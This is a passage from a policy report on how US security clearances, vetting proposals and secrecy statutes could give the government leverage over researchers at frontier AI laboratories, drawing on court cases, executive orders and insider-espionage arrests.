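Individuals cannot apply for a clearance themselves. A government agency, or a company already approved for classified work, has to sponsor them for a job that requires access. The rules forbid contractors from building up a reserve of cleared staff, so an AI laboratory cannot get its best researchers cleared as a precaution.

The candidate fills in a questionnaire, usually Standard Form 86, which is well over 100 pages long. It asks about her past homes and jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use and mental health. Deliberately giving a false answer is a federal crime. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most background investigations, checks her answers against official records. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators normally also interview her and people who know her.

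A Secret clearance typically takes several months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the legal research group LawAI. Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence material can take six months to over a year. Agencies sometimes grant interim access after partial checks.

An official then judges the results against the 13 guidelines in *SEAD 4*, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines have applied across the government since 2017.

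| Guideline | What might count against an applicant |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting the violent overthrow of the government |
| B. Foreign influence | Close relatives or large investments in another country |
| C. Foreign preference | Hiding a second passport |
| D. Sexual behavior | Conduct that is criminal or invites blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire |
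| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunkenness at work |
| H. Drug involvement | Recent illegal drug use |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that impairs judgement or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offences |
| K. Handling protected information | Leaking secrets, including an employer's |
| L. Outside activities | Consulting for a foreign company |
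| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system |

None of these leads to automatic refusal. Officials weigh the good and the bad across a person's life, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021) calls the "whole-person concept". If they are still in doubt afterwards, they must decide against the person.

The foreign influence guideline probably causes AI researchers the most trouble. If a US citizen born in Shanghai still has parents there, officials will ask whether the Chinese government could pressure her through them. This is a reasonable question, but she can do little to change the answer.

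Dual citizens can now get clearances more easily than they used to. ClearanceJobs (2017) reports that the foreign-preference guideline was the only one to change significantly when SEAD 4 replaced the earlier standards. Using a foreign passport could previously disqualify an applicant, but a second citizenship is now acceptable unless the applicant conceals it or it conflicts with American interests. LawAI says the drug standards may exclude or deter people from Silicon Valley, where drug use is more common.

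Once the candidate has her clearance, continuous vetting begins. Automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for new information about her, and she has to report most foreign travel and many foreign contacts. Officials used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years, but now they can learn of an arrest or a missed mortgage payment within days.

The government can suspend a researcher's access as soon as a concern arises, before she has had a chance to answer it. If she works for a contractor and officials then propose to revoke her clearance, they normally have to give her a written statement of reasons. She can reply, hire a lawyer, question witnesses at a hearing and appeal to a board. This may take a year or more, and she usually cannot do classified work in the meantime. The head of an agency can cut the process short by certifying that following it would endanger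 national security.

A researcher whose clearance is suspended depends on her employer throughout the process. If the company moves her to other work and no longer needs her to have access, the government usually stops the case without deciding it. The suspension then stays on her record unresolved, and she can clear it up only if she finds another sponsor.

### Citizenship and nuclear secrets

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, limits clearances to US citizens, including naturalized citizens. Green-card holders are not eligible. An Indian engineer who waits fifteen years for a green card must normally wait five more before she can apply for citizenship, and a company can sponsor her for a clearance only after she becomes a citizen.

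Agencies can make an exception to the citizenship requirement for a foreigner with special expertise that they cannot find in a citizen. She gets a limited access authorization, which covers one project and information classified no higher than Secret. She may see only what the United States could release to her own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of her life. In practice, these conditions rule out most Chinese citizens. LawAI notes that the citizenship requirement excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in the United States from crisis work.

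Congress set up a separate system for nuclear weapons information in the Atomic Energy Act. Information about weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works for a private company and has never seen a government document. People who need access generally require a Q or L clearance from the Department of Energy, which applies the SEAD 4 guidelines but has its own hearings and appeals. The limited access authorization for foreigners does not cover nuclear weapons data. These rules affect the few laboratory employees who test whether a model could help someone build a bomb, since they may need to compare its answers with the real designs.

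### *Egan* and *Webster*

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court made it very hard to challenge the loss of a clearance. Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record. He asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, to review the denial. The Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it had been right to deny the clearance.

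The Court reasoned that officials granting a clearance are trying to predict whether someone might one day betray a secret, possibly under pressure, and that an outsider cannot easily say how much risk is too much. This makes a good deal of sense, since officials may have to act on a hint from a foreign intelligence service that they cannot explain in open court without endangering their source. But an official with a bad motive can give the same reason for not explaining a decision.

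A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court ruled in the case of a technician whom the CIA had dismissed after he told the agency he was gay. It held that the statute gave the CIA's director so much discretion that judges could not review whether the dismissal was justified. But they could hear the technician's constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly barred them from doing so.

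*Webster* concerned a dismissal rather than a clearance, and it has helped people with clearances less than one might expect. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that courts cannot hear even a constitutional claim if it challenges the substance of a clearance decision. The same court had allowed challenges to the methods officials use, agreeing in a 1993 case to consider whether the questions on a clearance form violated employees' privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves.

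In 2008 the Energy Department revoked the clearance of Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born American physicist at a naval nuclear laboratory near Pittsburgh, after he had publicly criticized American foreign policy and the FBI's treatment of Muslims. A senior official ended his appeal by invoking national security. The Third Circuit accepted that it could hear constitutional claims about a revocation, but El-Ganayni could not win without a court examining the department's reasons, which *Egan* did not allow. A cleared AI researcher who criticizes the government could end up in the same position.

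### Mark Zaid

Since 2025 the Trump administration has tested the limits of *Egan* by revoking clearances without any of the usual process. The leading case concerns Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented intelligence officers and whistleblowers, including, in 2019, the one whose complaint led to President Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and suggested that someone should sue him for treason.

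On March 22, 2025, President Trump listed the lawyer Mark Zaid in a memorandum among people whose access to classified information was "no longer in the national interest". Agencies revoked his clearance without an investigation or a hearing. In *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the only reason for the revocation was Zaid's choice of clients. He ruled in December that Zaid would probably succeed in showing that the government had violated the First Amendment, due process and his clients' right to a lawyer.

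Ali avoided *Egan* by treating the case as one about how the clearance was revoked. Nobody had assessed whether Zaid was a security risk, so there was no expert judgement for the court to second-guess. This reasoning works well when a president announces a revocation in a memorandum. It would work much less well if an agency had opened an ordinary case against Zaid and found a problem under one of the 13 guidelines. Ali's order explicitly leaves the government free to do that for independent reasons.

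The due-process claim also depended on the publicity. Zaid had to show that the government had damaged his reputation as well as his career, and he could point to speeches, interviews and a press release. An AI engineer who received only a confidential letter would find it much harder to show damage to their reputation.

The government said in January 2026 that it would obey the injunction and reinstate Zaid's clearance while it appealed, according to Law360's *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid*. The D.C. Circuit heard the appeal on May 14. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Judge Neomi Rao thought courts could not review the substance of a revocation. She also asked what would happen if a president cancelled the orders that set out the normal process and then decided an individual case himself. Zaid's lawyer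 insisted that a court could still review how the president had made the decision. The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

### The law firms

Trump also used clearances against whole law firms. The WilmerHale opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) traces the campaign to a memorandum of February 25, 2025. The memorandum suspended the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted Trump. Orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey went further by restricting the firms' access to federal buildings and officials and requiring government contractors to disclose any business with them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*.

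These four firms sued and won. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that no president had issued such an order before. By June 2025, every court that had considered one of the orders had permanently blocked the entire order, according to the same court's decision in *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025).

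Other firms settled. Trump withdrew an order against Paul Weiss within a week, after the firm promised $40 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Several more firms made similar deals before he issued any order against them. The threat worked on some rich and well-advised firms, even though it later failed in court. But the clearances were probably the smaller part of the threat, since most of these firms' lawyers never handle classified information, and the threat to their corporate clients could have ruined the firms.

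In March 2026 the Justice Department told the D.C. Circuit that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind. It has asked the judges to consider each section of the orders separately, so that some can remain in force if others are struck down (Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*). A court that follows *Egan* might well strike down the restrictions on building access and contracts but leave the clearance suspensions in place.

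At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, argued that a president could revoke someone's clearance because of their race or religion, or because they refused to pay him a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). Kambli accepted that a Democratic president could do the same to every lawyer who represents a Republican. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

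Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reports that the judges also questioned the government's use of "national interest" in place of "national security". Almost any grievance could count as a national interest, so a ruling that accepted the phrase would undermine most of Ali's reasoning. On November 19, the firms were still waiting for a decision, and their lawyer, Paul Clement, said he could imagine the case reaching the Supreme Court (Simson 2026, *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

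A ruling in a related dispute gives Zaid and the firms some support. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit held that the CIA had to follow its own rules on dismissals even when the order came from the top, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. The officers had worked on diversity programmes. The government has asked the full court to review the decision (Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row*).

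### Chris Krebs and SentinelOne

The nearest precedent for an AI laboratory is the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company in California. One of its executives, Chris Krebs, had run the government's cybersecurity agency during Trump's first term, until Trump fired him for saying that the 2020 election had been secure. On April 9, 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance, ordered an investigation into his time in office, and suspended the clearances of people at organizations associated with him, including SentinelOne. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025) says the suspensions would last while officials reviewed whether those clearances were in the national interest.

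Nobody had accused Krebs's colleagues of anything. SentinelOne said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it would cooperate with a review (Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*). Krebs resigned a week later, telling colleagues that "this is my fight, not the company's" (The Record's *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’*).

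Krebs may have left mainly because of the investigation, which he said he wanted to focus on fighting (Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025)). But by threatening the security clearances of fewer than ten people, the White House had also given his employer, SentinelOne, an obvious reason to want him gone. A government could use the same method to push an AI company to part with an outspoken executive. Neither Krebs nor SentinelOne appears to have sued, and the administration does not appear to have announced the outcome of its review.

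People who work directly for the government are more exposed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, revoked the clearances of 37 current and former officials, whom she accused of politicizing or leaking intelligence. One of them was Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's chief data scientist. He could not do his job without a clearance, whereas Krebs could have kept advising SentinelOne's commercial customers.

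### The Oppenheimer case

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, did get a hearing. After the war he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee. The committee's advice in 1949 against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb made him enemies, among them Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chairman in 1953.

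That November a former congressional aide, William Borden, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. In December Strauss suggested that Oppenheimer might prefer to quietly resign his post as a consultant, but he refused. The commission sent him 24 charges. All but one concerned his left-wing friends and associations, and the last was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

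Some of the charges were serious. Oppenheimer had admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend's suggestion that he might pass information to the Soviet Union. An official today would consider such a lie grave under the personal-conduct guideline. But the commission had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947.

The hearing ran from April 12 to May 6, 1954, and was badly unfair. The FBI bugged Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and sent reports to Strauss. His chief lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when classified matters came up. Vannevar Bush, who had organized American military research during the war, warned the board that it seemed to be trying a man for his opinions.

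The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer, although it found that he was loyal and had kept secrets well. On June 29, the day before his clearance would have expired, the commission upheld the decision by four votes to one. Henry Smyth, its only scientist, dissented. Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin argue in *American Prometheus* (2005) that Strauss wanted to destroy Oppenheimer's influence, and the timing suggests that protecting secrets was not his only aim.

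Oppenheimer lost his say in nuclear policy but kept his post as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which did not require a clearance. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested, and many physicists shunned Edward Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. Colleagues who advised the government had seen what could happen to someone who gave unwelcome advice, but it is hard to measure how many kept quiet as a result. Qian Xuesen, who had lost his clearance four years earlier, was still waiting for permission to leave for China.

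In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer died, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance. She did so because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

### From a person's clearance to the company

A company that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance. An agency or an existing contractor has to sponsor the company, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) examines its ownership, its record and any foreign influence over it. Large foreign investors can therefore complicate a laboratory's application.

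DCSA also looks at who runs the company. The senior manager in overall charge, the chair of the board, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all hold clearances at the level of the facility clearance. Other directors and executives can stay uncleared if the board formally excludes them from classified information and from decisions that could affect classified contracts.

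This lets the government cause problems for a whole company by revoking one person's clearance. Suppose the chief executive of an AI laboratory is the senior manager on its facility clearance, and officials suspend her personal clearance after she criticizes the president. The company cannot exclude her from classified access and keep her in charge, because the rules require the person in charge to be cleared. DCSA could invalidate the facility clearance until the company appoints someone else. That would stop the company from winning new classified contracts and might endanger existing ones.

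The company could move the classified work into a subsidiary with its own cleared managers and exclude the parent company's executives. Many foreign-owned contractors already use such arrangements. But this would take months and need DCSA's approval.

### How much of this work AI laboratories do

Anthropic has held a Top Secret facility clearance, and OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said cleared engineers would help the government use the models and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. It had made a similar promise in 2025 about its work with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The cleared staff at such companies probably also include some security specialists, a few executives and the people who test models for nuclear or cyberattack risks.

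No frontier laboratory publishes how many of its employees hold clearances. The share is likely to be small, partly because the rules forbid companies from building a pool of cleared employees. Laboratories can also reach classified networks through contractors such as Palantir and Amazon, which have their own cleared workers. The people who design and train new models mostly work on unclassified systems, often alongside colleagues who could not get a clearance because they are not citizens.

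The money involved is also small. Reuters reports that, according to Anthropic, government agencies account for under 1 percent of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, so the agencies' share would be less than $163 million, and only some of that can have come from classified work. Anthropic's figure may leave out sales to contractors who use the models on the government's behalf.

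Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the supply-chain designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If so, most of the lost business must have come from other customers, since the government never bought that much. Reuters reports that the prospectus lists a change in the government's view of Anthropic as one of the risks of selling to agencies. A laboratory that lost its facility clearance might likewise worry more about losing commercial customers than about losing government contracts.

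A hypothetical laboratory earns $30 billion a year, including $150 million from classified work by 30 cleared engineers. In March 2027 the government suspends the clearance of one engineer, a US citizen whose brother-in-law works for a technology company in Shenzhen. She must stop classified work that day. The laboratory moves her to its commercial products at the same salary and looks for a replacement, who may need a year to get cleared. If each engineer accounts for an equal share of the classified revenue, her absence costs the laboratory up to $5 million, or less than 0.02 percent of its annual revenue. Losing all 30 engineers from classified work for a year would cost it 0.5 percent.

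Her colleague runs the training of the laboratory's next model. Without him the model might be months late, which could cost the company far more than losing all its classified business. But the government can't suspend his clearance, because he has never had one.

The engineer may still give in to a threat that her employer could ignore. If she hopes to return to a defense contractor or an intelligence agency, suspension of her clearance could disqualify her from most of the jobs she wants. She might therefore decline to sign an open letter about autonomous weapons, even though the laboratory would have been happy to keep her on.

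### The four tests

| Official act | Which key staff it reaches | How fast it acts | Can it single out one person? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying or refusing a clearance | Staff moving to classified work | At once, because the person has to wait for approval | Yes | Hardly ever on the merits |
| Suspending a clearance | Cleared staff | At once | Yes | Rarely before the agency has decided the case |
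| Revoking it after the normal process | Cleared staff | Over months or years, usually with access already suspended | Yes | Mainly whether officials followed the procedure |
| Revoking it by presidential order | Cleared staff, and sometimes their colleagues | Within days | Yes | District courts say yes, but the D.C. Circuit has yet to rule |
| Invalidating a facility clearance | Everyone on the company's classified work | Over days or weeks | No, although one executive's suspension can be the cause | Uncertain |

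An official's best way to avoid the courts would be to suspend a clearance under one of the 13 guidelines and then delay the decision. The employee would have trouble proving a bad motive, and under *Egan* a judge could not review whether the concern was justified. But at a frontier laboratory this tactic would seldom affect the people who build the models, unless the government adopted one of the proposals to require vetting of all frontier staff.

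## Extending vetting or secrecy to all frontier research

Most researchers at frontier laboratories will never need a security clearance, so the government cannot threaten to take one away. It would gain similar leverage if they needed official approval to do their ordinary jobs. An official could then stop an American citizen from training a model, a power that immigration and export rules do not give.

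The government could help companies vet their staff, write vetting into contracts, or make it a condition of a licence. Congress could also require vetting. The most drastic step would be to classify the research, so that anyone doing it would need a clearance.

### The offer of help

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Section 4(c) gave the Defense and Energy departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI. The help these agencies may offer includes threat intelligence, joint security exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting".

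Companies have good reason to want this. A laboratory can check an applicant's degree and criminal record, but it cannot know whether her former business partner works for Chinese intelligence. The clause does not require anyone to get official approval, and a company can ignore the advice it receives. But few companies would leave someone in charge of model weights after the NSA had warned against it, so officials could gain a say over individual jobs without any legal power over them.

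A company that sells to the government may also feel less free to refuse, because the Defense Secretary has a leading role in both the contracts and the partnerships. Section 3(b) of the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Those policies do not mention vetting, so turning down help with it would not by itself be a reason to lose a contract. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) raises a similar worry, that joining the memorandum's planned reserve of outside AI experts might become an informal expectation of doing business with the Pentagon.

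The 120 days ended on October 3. By early December no agency appears to have announced a vetting partnership, though both sides might prefer to keep one quiet. Four days after the deadline, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked the Pentagon to find out what counterintelligence measures the frontier developers had and how they controlled employees' access, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. His request suggests that he probably didn't know of a working programme.

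The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have advertised counterintelligence jobs, most of which pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

### Contracts, licences and a new law

The Pentagon already decides who may work on its classified contracts. In September Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would extend its scrutiny to the rest of a supplier's company. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* reports that suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of models, and recertify this at least every 90 days. The bill covers companies that have or want AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

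As reported, the bill would not set a vetting standard or let the Pentagon reject individual employees. Officials who saw a company's policies every three months could still press it to change them. A laboratory that earns less than 1 percent of its revenue from the government, as Anthropic does, could afford to give up government work.

Licences are harder to avoid, and the Commerce Department could make vetting a condition of the licences foreign employees need. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that when the department lifted its June controls on Anthropic's models, it said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". But vetting conditions on these licences would not affect citizens or green-card holders. To cover them, the government would need to license the development or release of models.

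The president's June 2 order on AI security expressly does not authorize that. A House bill introduced on November 10 would go further by requiring companies to let the NSA review powerful models before release and generally to follow its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The reviews would examine what a model can do rather than who built it, though the NSA might conceivably recommend limiting which employees can access the weights.

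Congress could also require vetting directly, as it has in other private industries. Since 2002, the FBI has had to check people who work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, including those at private laboratories. Nuclear power companies must investigate workers before letting them into sensitive areas unescorted. Neither group needs a security clearance. A similar law for AI would cover citizens, and a company could not escape it by giving up government contracts. None of the bills described here would require such vetting.

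### Secrecy by statute

Officials cannot simply declare a company's training methods secret. Under a 2009 executive order, they may classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. The order also forbids them to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. This information is "born secret", meaning that the restrictions apply from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, until the government declassifies it.

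In 1979, the government used the Act to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to classified documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication for about six months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violated the First Amendment.

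If a model explained how to build a nuclear weapon, its answer might fall under the Act. But the methods used to train the model are not information about nuclear weapons, even if someone could later use the model to design one. Congress could write a born-secret law for AI, but it would struggle to define what was secret. The same methods can produce a coding assistant or a tool for cyberattacks, and thousands of people outside the United States already know many of them.

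The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private inventions in any field, but only when someone applies for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Someone who violates an order can go to prison for up to two years.

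In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order on his patent application for an encryption device. The government withdrew it after he and his university protested. An AI laboratory could avoid such an order more easily by not applying for a patent, and it would probably prefer to keep its best training methods as trade secrets.

Neither statute therefore clearly covers frontier AI research. Without a new law, the government could most easily classify the research by funding it or taking control of it.

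### Graded vetting

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel propose something much milder. Each laboratory would adopt a technology control plan, a written procedure for deciding who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Defense contractors and chipmakers have used these plans for decades. A laboratory would also need to record staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can generate controlled information that is not in any of the company's files.

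The amount of vetting would depend on the harm an employee could do.

| What the employee can do | Vetting proposed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work | A check of immigration status and a search of government watch lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons and cyber tests | A review of travel, personal contacts and business ties involving countries of concern |
| Move raw model weights or disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from those for clearances |

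The review of foreign ties comes from a State Department rule for foreign companies that receive American military technology. Under the rule, nationality alone does not disqualify an employee, but close contact with certain countries can.

The company would make the final decision under this scheme, so the government would have little direct control. The government would have more if it supplied the background checks, especially for the engineers who handle raw weights. There may be only a few of these engineers, but a company might struggle to finish a model without them.

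The SL5 standard is named after the highest of five security levels that the research institute RAND described in 2024. That level is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence agencies. The SL5 Task Force also proposes graduated vetting, along with monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security. A voluntary standard gives officials no power over anyone's job. But if a contract or law required companies to meet it, whoever judged compliance could fail a company for keeping a particular engineer in a sensitive role.

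### Two pictures of a cleared project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI, because he thought no start-up could keep the technology safe from China. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would need clearances, be constantly monitored and have less freedom to leave. The companies might formally volunteer, and their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble a defense contractor's.

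Aschenbrenner both predicted and argued for such a project, but as of early December 2026 the government had not announced one. The project would give the state more control over researchers than anything else discussed here. A citizen who lost her clearance could not work on the most advanced models, and under *Egan* a court could not review whether she deserved to lose it. Most foreign researchers could not join the project.

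*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a fictional scenario about an AI company called OpenBrain. A Pentagon contract requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most get one, but the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and staff who sympathize with AI safety, the last group for fear that they might become whistleblowers. One spy, who is not a Chinese citizen, remains at the company.

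The story's mechanism is plausible, though the story is not evidence that any of this will happen. Officials could impose such a deadline through a contract, without a new law from Congress. A company with two months to comply could not wait for appeals, so it would have to replace anyone whose clearance was in doubt.

### Two arrests

There is good evidence that insiders at AI companies steal secrets. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage in January 2026. Ding, a Chinese citizen, had joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. The Justice Department alleged in its 2024 indictment that he copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China, one of which he had founded. It also alleged that he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China.

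Ding began copying files about three years after he was hired. A background check in 2019 might well have found nothing, but monitoring of large uploads, foreign travel and outside businesses could have exposed him much earlier. His case is a better argument for watching what people do with sensitive files than for a single check when they join.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with the government. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 to illegally intercepting communications. He is not charged with espionage, and prosecutors have not publicly alleged that he worked for a foreign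 government.

Mint's *Who is Abdulrahman Alfozan?* reports that OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. He had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had spent about five years at Meta, so it is hard to know what a background check would have found. If the allegations are true, ordinary building security worked better than vetting, since an employee found the recorder and cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room.

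### Why nationality is a poor test

After Alfozan's arrest, Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, Mint reports. But Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with a green card, so neither a ban on Chinese staff nor the export rules on "foreign persons" would have covered him.

US citizens can also help foreign competitors. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people, two of them US citizens, with conspiring to export advanced Nvidia chips to China illegally, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). These are only charges, and none of the four is known to have worked at a frontier laboratory, but the case illustrates how a nationality test would miss such citizens.

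Nationality has some relevance, because the Chinese government can put pressure on a researcher through her family in China, but it can do so just as easily if she has become an American citizen. Asking about her relatives, money and outside work would identify the risk more accurately than asking about her citizenship.

Suppose a laboratory employs 200 Chinese citizens, two of whom are spies. If it dismisses all 200, it loses 198 honest engineers along with the two spies, and some of those engineers may go to work for its Chinese competitors. China could still recruit an American, such as one with gambling debts. Executives need watching too. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, told The Straits Times that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of an executive falling prey to a spy.

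### California's rules on background reports

Most frontier laboratories are headquartered in California, where an employer that commissions a background report on an employee from an outside investigator must describe the inquiry in writing, get the employee's permission and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

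Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive material and give the laboratory only a recommendation, and that Congress could override the state's procedures for a narrow set of jobs. Both ideas would help protect intelligence sources. But an engineer who never saw the evidence could not point out that investigators had confused her with someone of the same name, or find out whether officials had objected to her politics.

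### How a vetting body could punish dissent

The United States has vetted a whole private industry before. During the Korean War, the Coast Guard screened hundreds of thousands of seamen and dockworkers to keep out possible saboteurs. The screening began in July 1950 under an agreement between the government, shipping companies and unions, and Congress gave it a legal basis the following month. The Coast Guard barred thousands of workers from their jobs, including many left-wing union activists. It did not have to tell them the specific accusations against them or who had made them.

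In *Parker v. Lester* (1955), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that this violated due process. The seamen wanted private-sector jobs, whereas *Egan* concerned access to the government's own secrets. An AI researcher barred from unclassified work at a private company could make the same argument as the seamen, though a modern court might give more weight to the government's security concerns.

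A federal judge has found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them, so researchers would have reason to be suspicious. If the same officials could influence who kept access to a model, an engineer might withhold criticism even without being threatened.

Three safeguards would make abuse more difficult:

- Published criteria would limit the grounds for refusal. They should state that lawful speech, including criticism of the government or an employer, is not one of them.
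- Written reasons would let an employee correct mistakes. Where the evidence is secret, officials could give her a summary.
- An appeal should go to someone independent of both the vetting agency and the officials who negotiate with her company. It needs a short deadline, because a researcher who wins after 18 months may find that her team has finished the model without her.

The law on dangerous pathogens offers a partial model. Congress listed who may not handle them, mostly on grounds that officials can verify, such as a serious criminal conviction. The list also includes people whom an intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being foreign agents. A purely factual list would leave little room for political favoritism, but it would probably have let Ding through. Letting officials use their judgement may catch more spies, but it also allows them to exclude more critics.

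The government could reduce that risk further by publishing the number of refusals at each company. An unusually high number at one company would give Congress and the courts a reason to ask questions, though it would not prove retaliation, since that company's staff might have more foreign ties.

Whistleblowers would need separate protection. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a bill that would protect employees of AI companies who report security weaknesses or serious dangers. The bill, pending since May 2025, mainly covers retaliation at work, so it might not help someone whose company removed her on a government agency's advice.

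### The four tests

| Official act | Which key staff it reaches | How fast it acts | Can it single out one person? | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a willing company against an employee | Anyone the company asks officials to vet | Within days | Yes | Doubtful, because the company makes the decision |
| Requiring vetting in a contract | Whoever the contract covers, including citizens | Over months | Only if officials can reject individuals | Uncertain |
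| Requiring vetting by statute | Everyone in the listed jobs | Slowly to begin with, because Congress has to act | Yes | Probably, on due-process grounds |
| Classifying the research | Everyone who works on it | Slowly, unless the company agrees | Yes, through the person's clearance | Hardly ever on the merits |

A statute would reach far more people than voluntary advice, but they could challenge decisions made under it. With voluntary advice, an engineer whose employer moved her after a phone call from the NSA might never learn that the government was involved.

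## Conscription and other compulsory service

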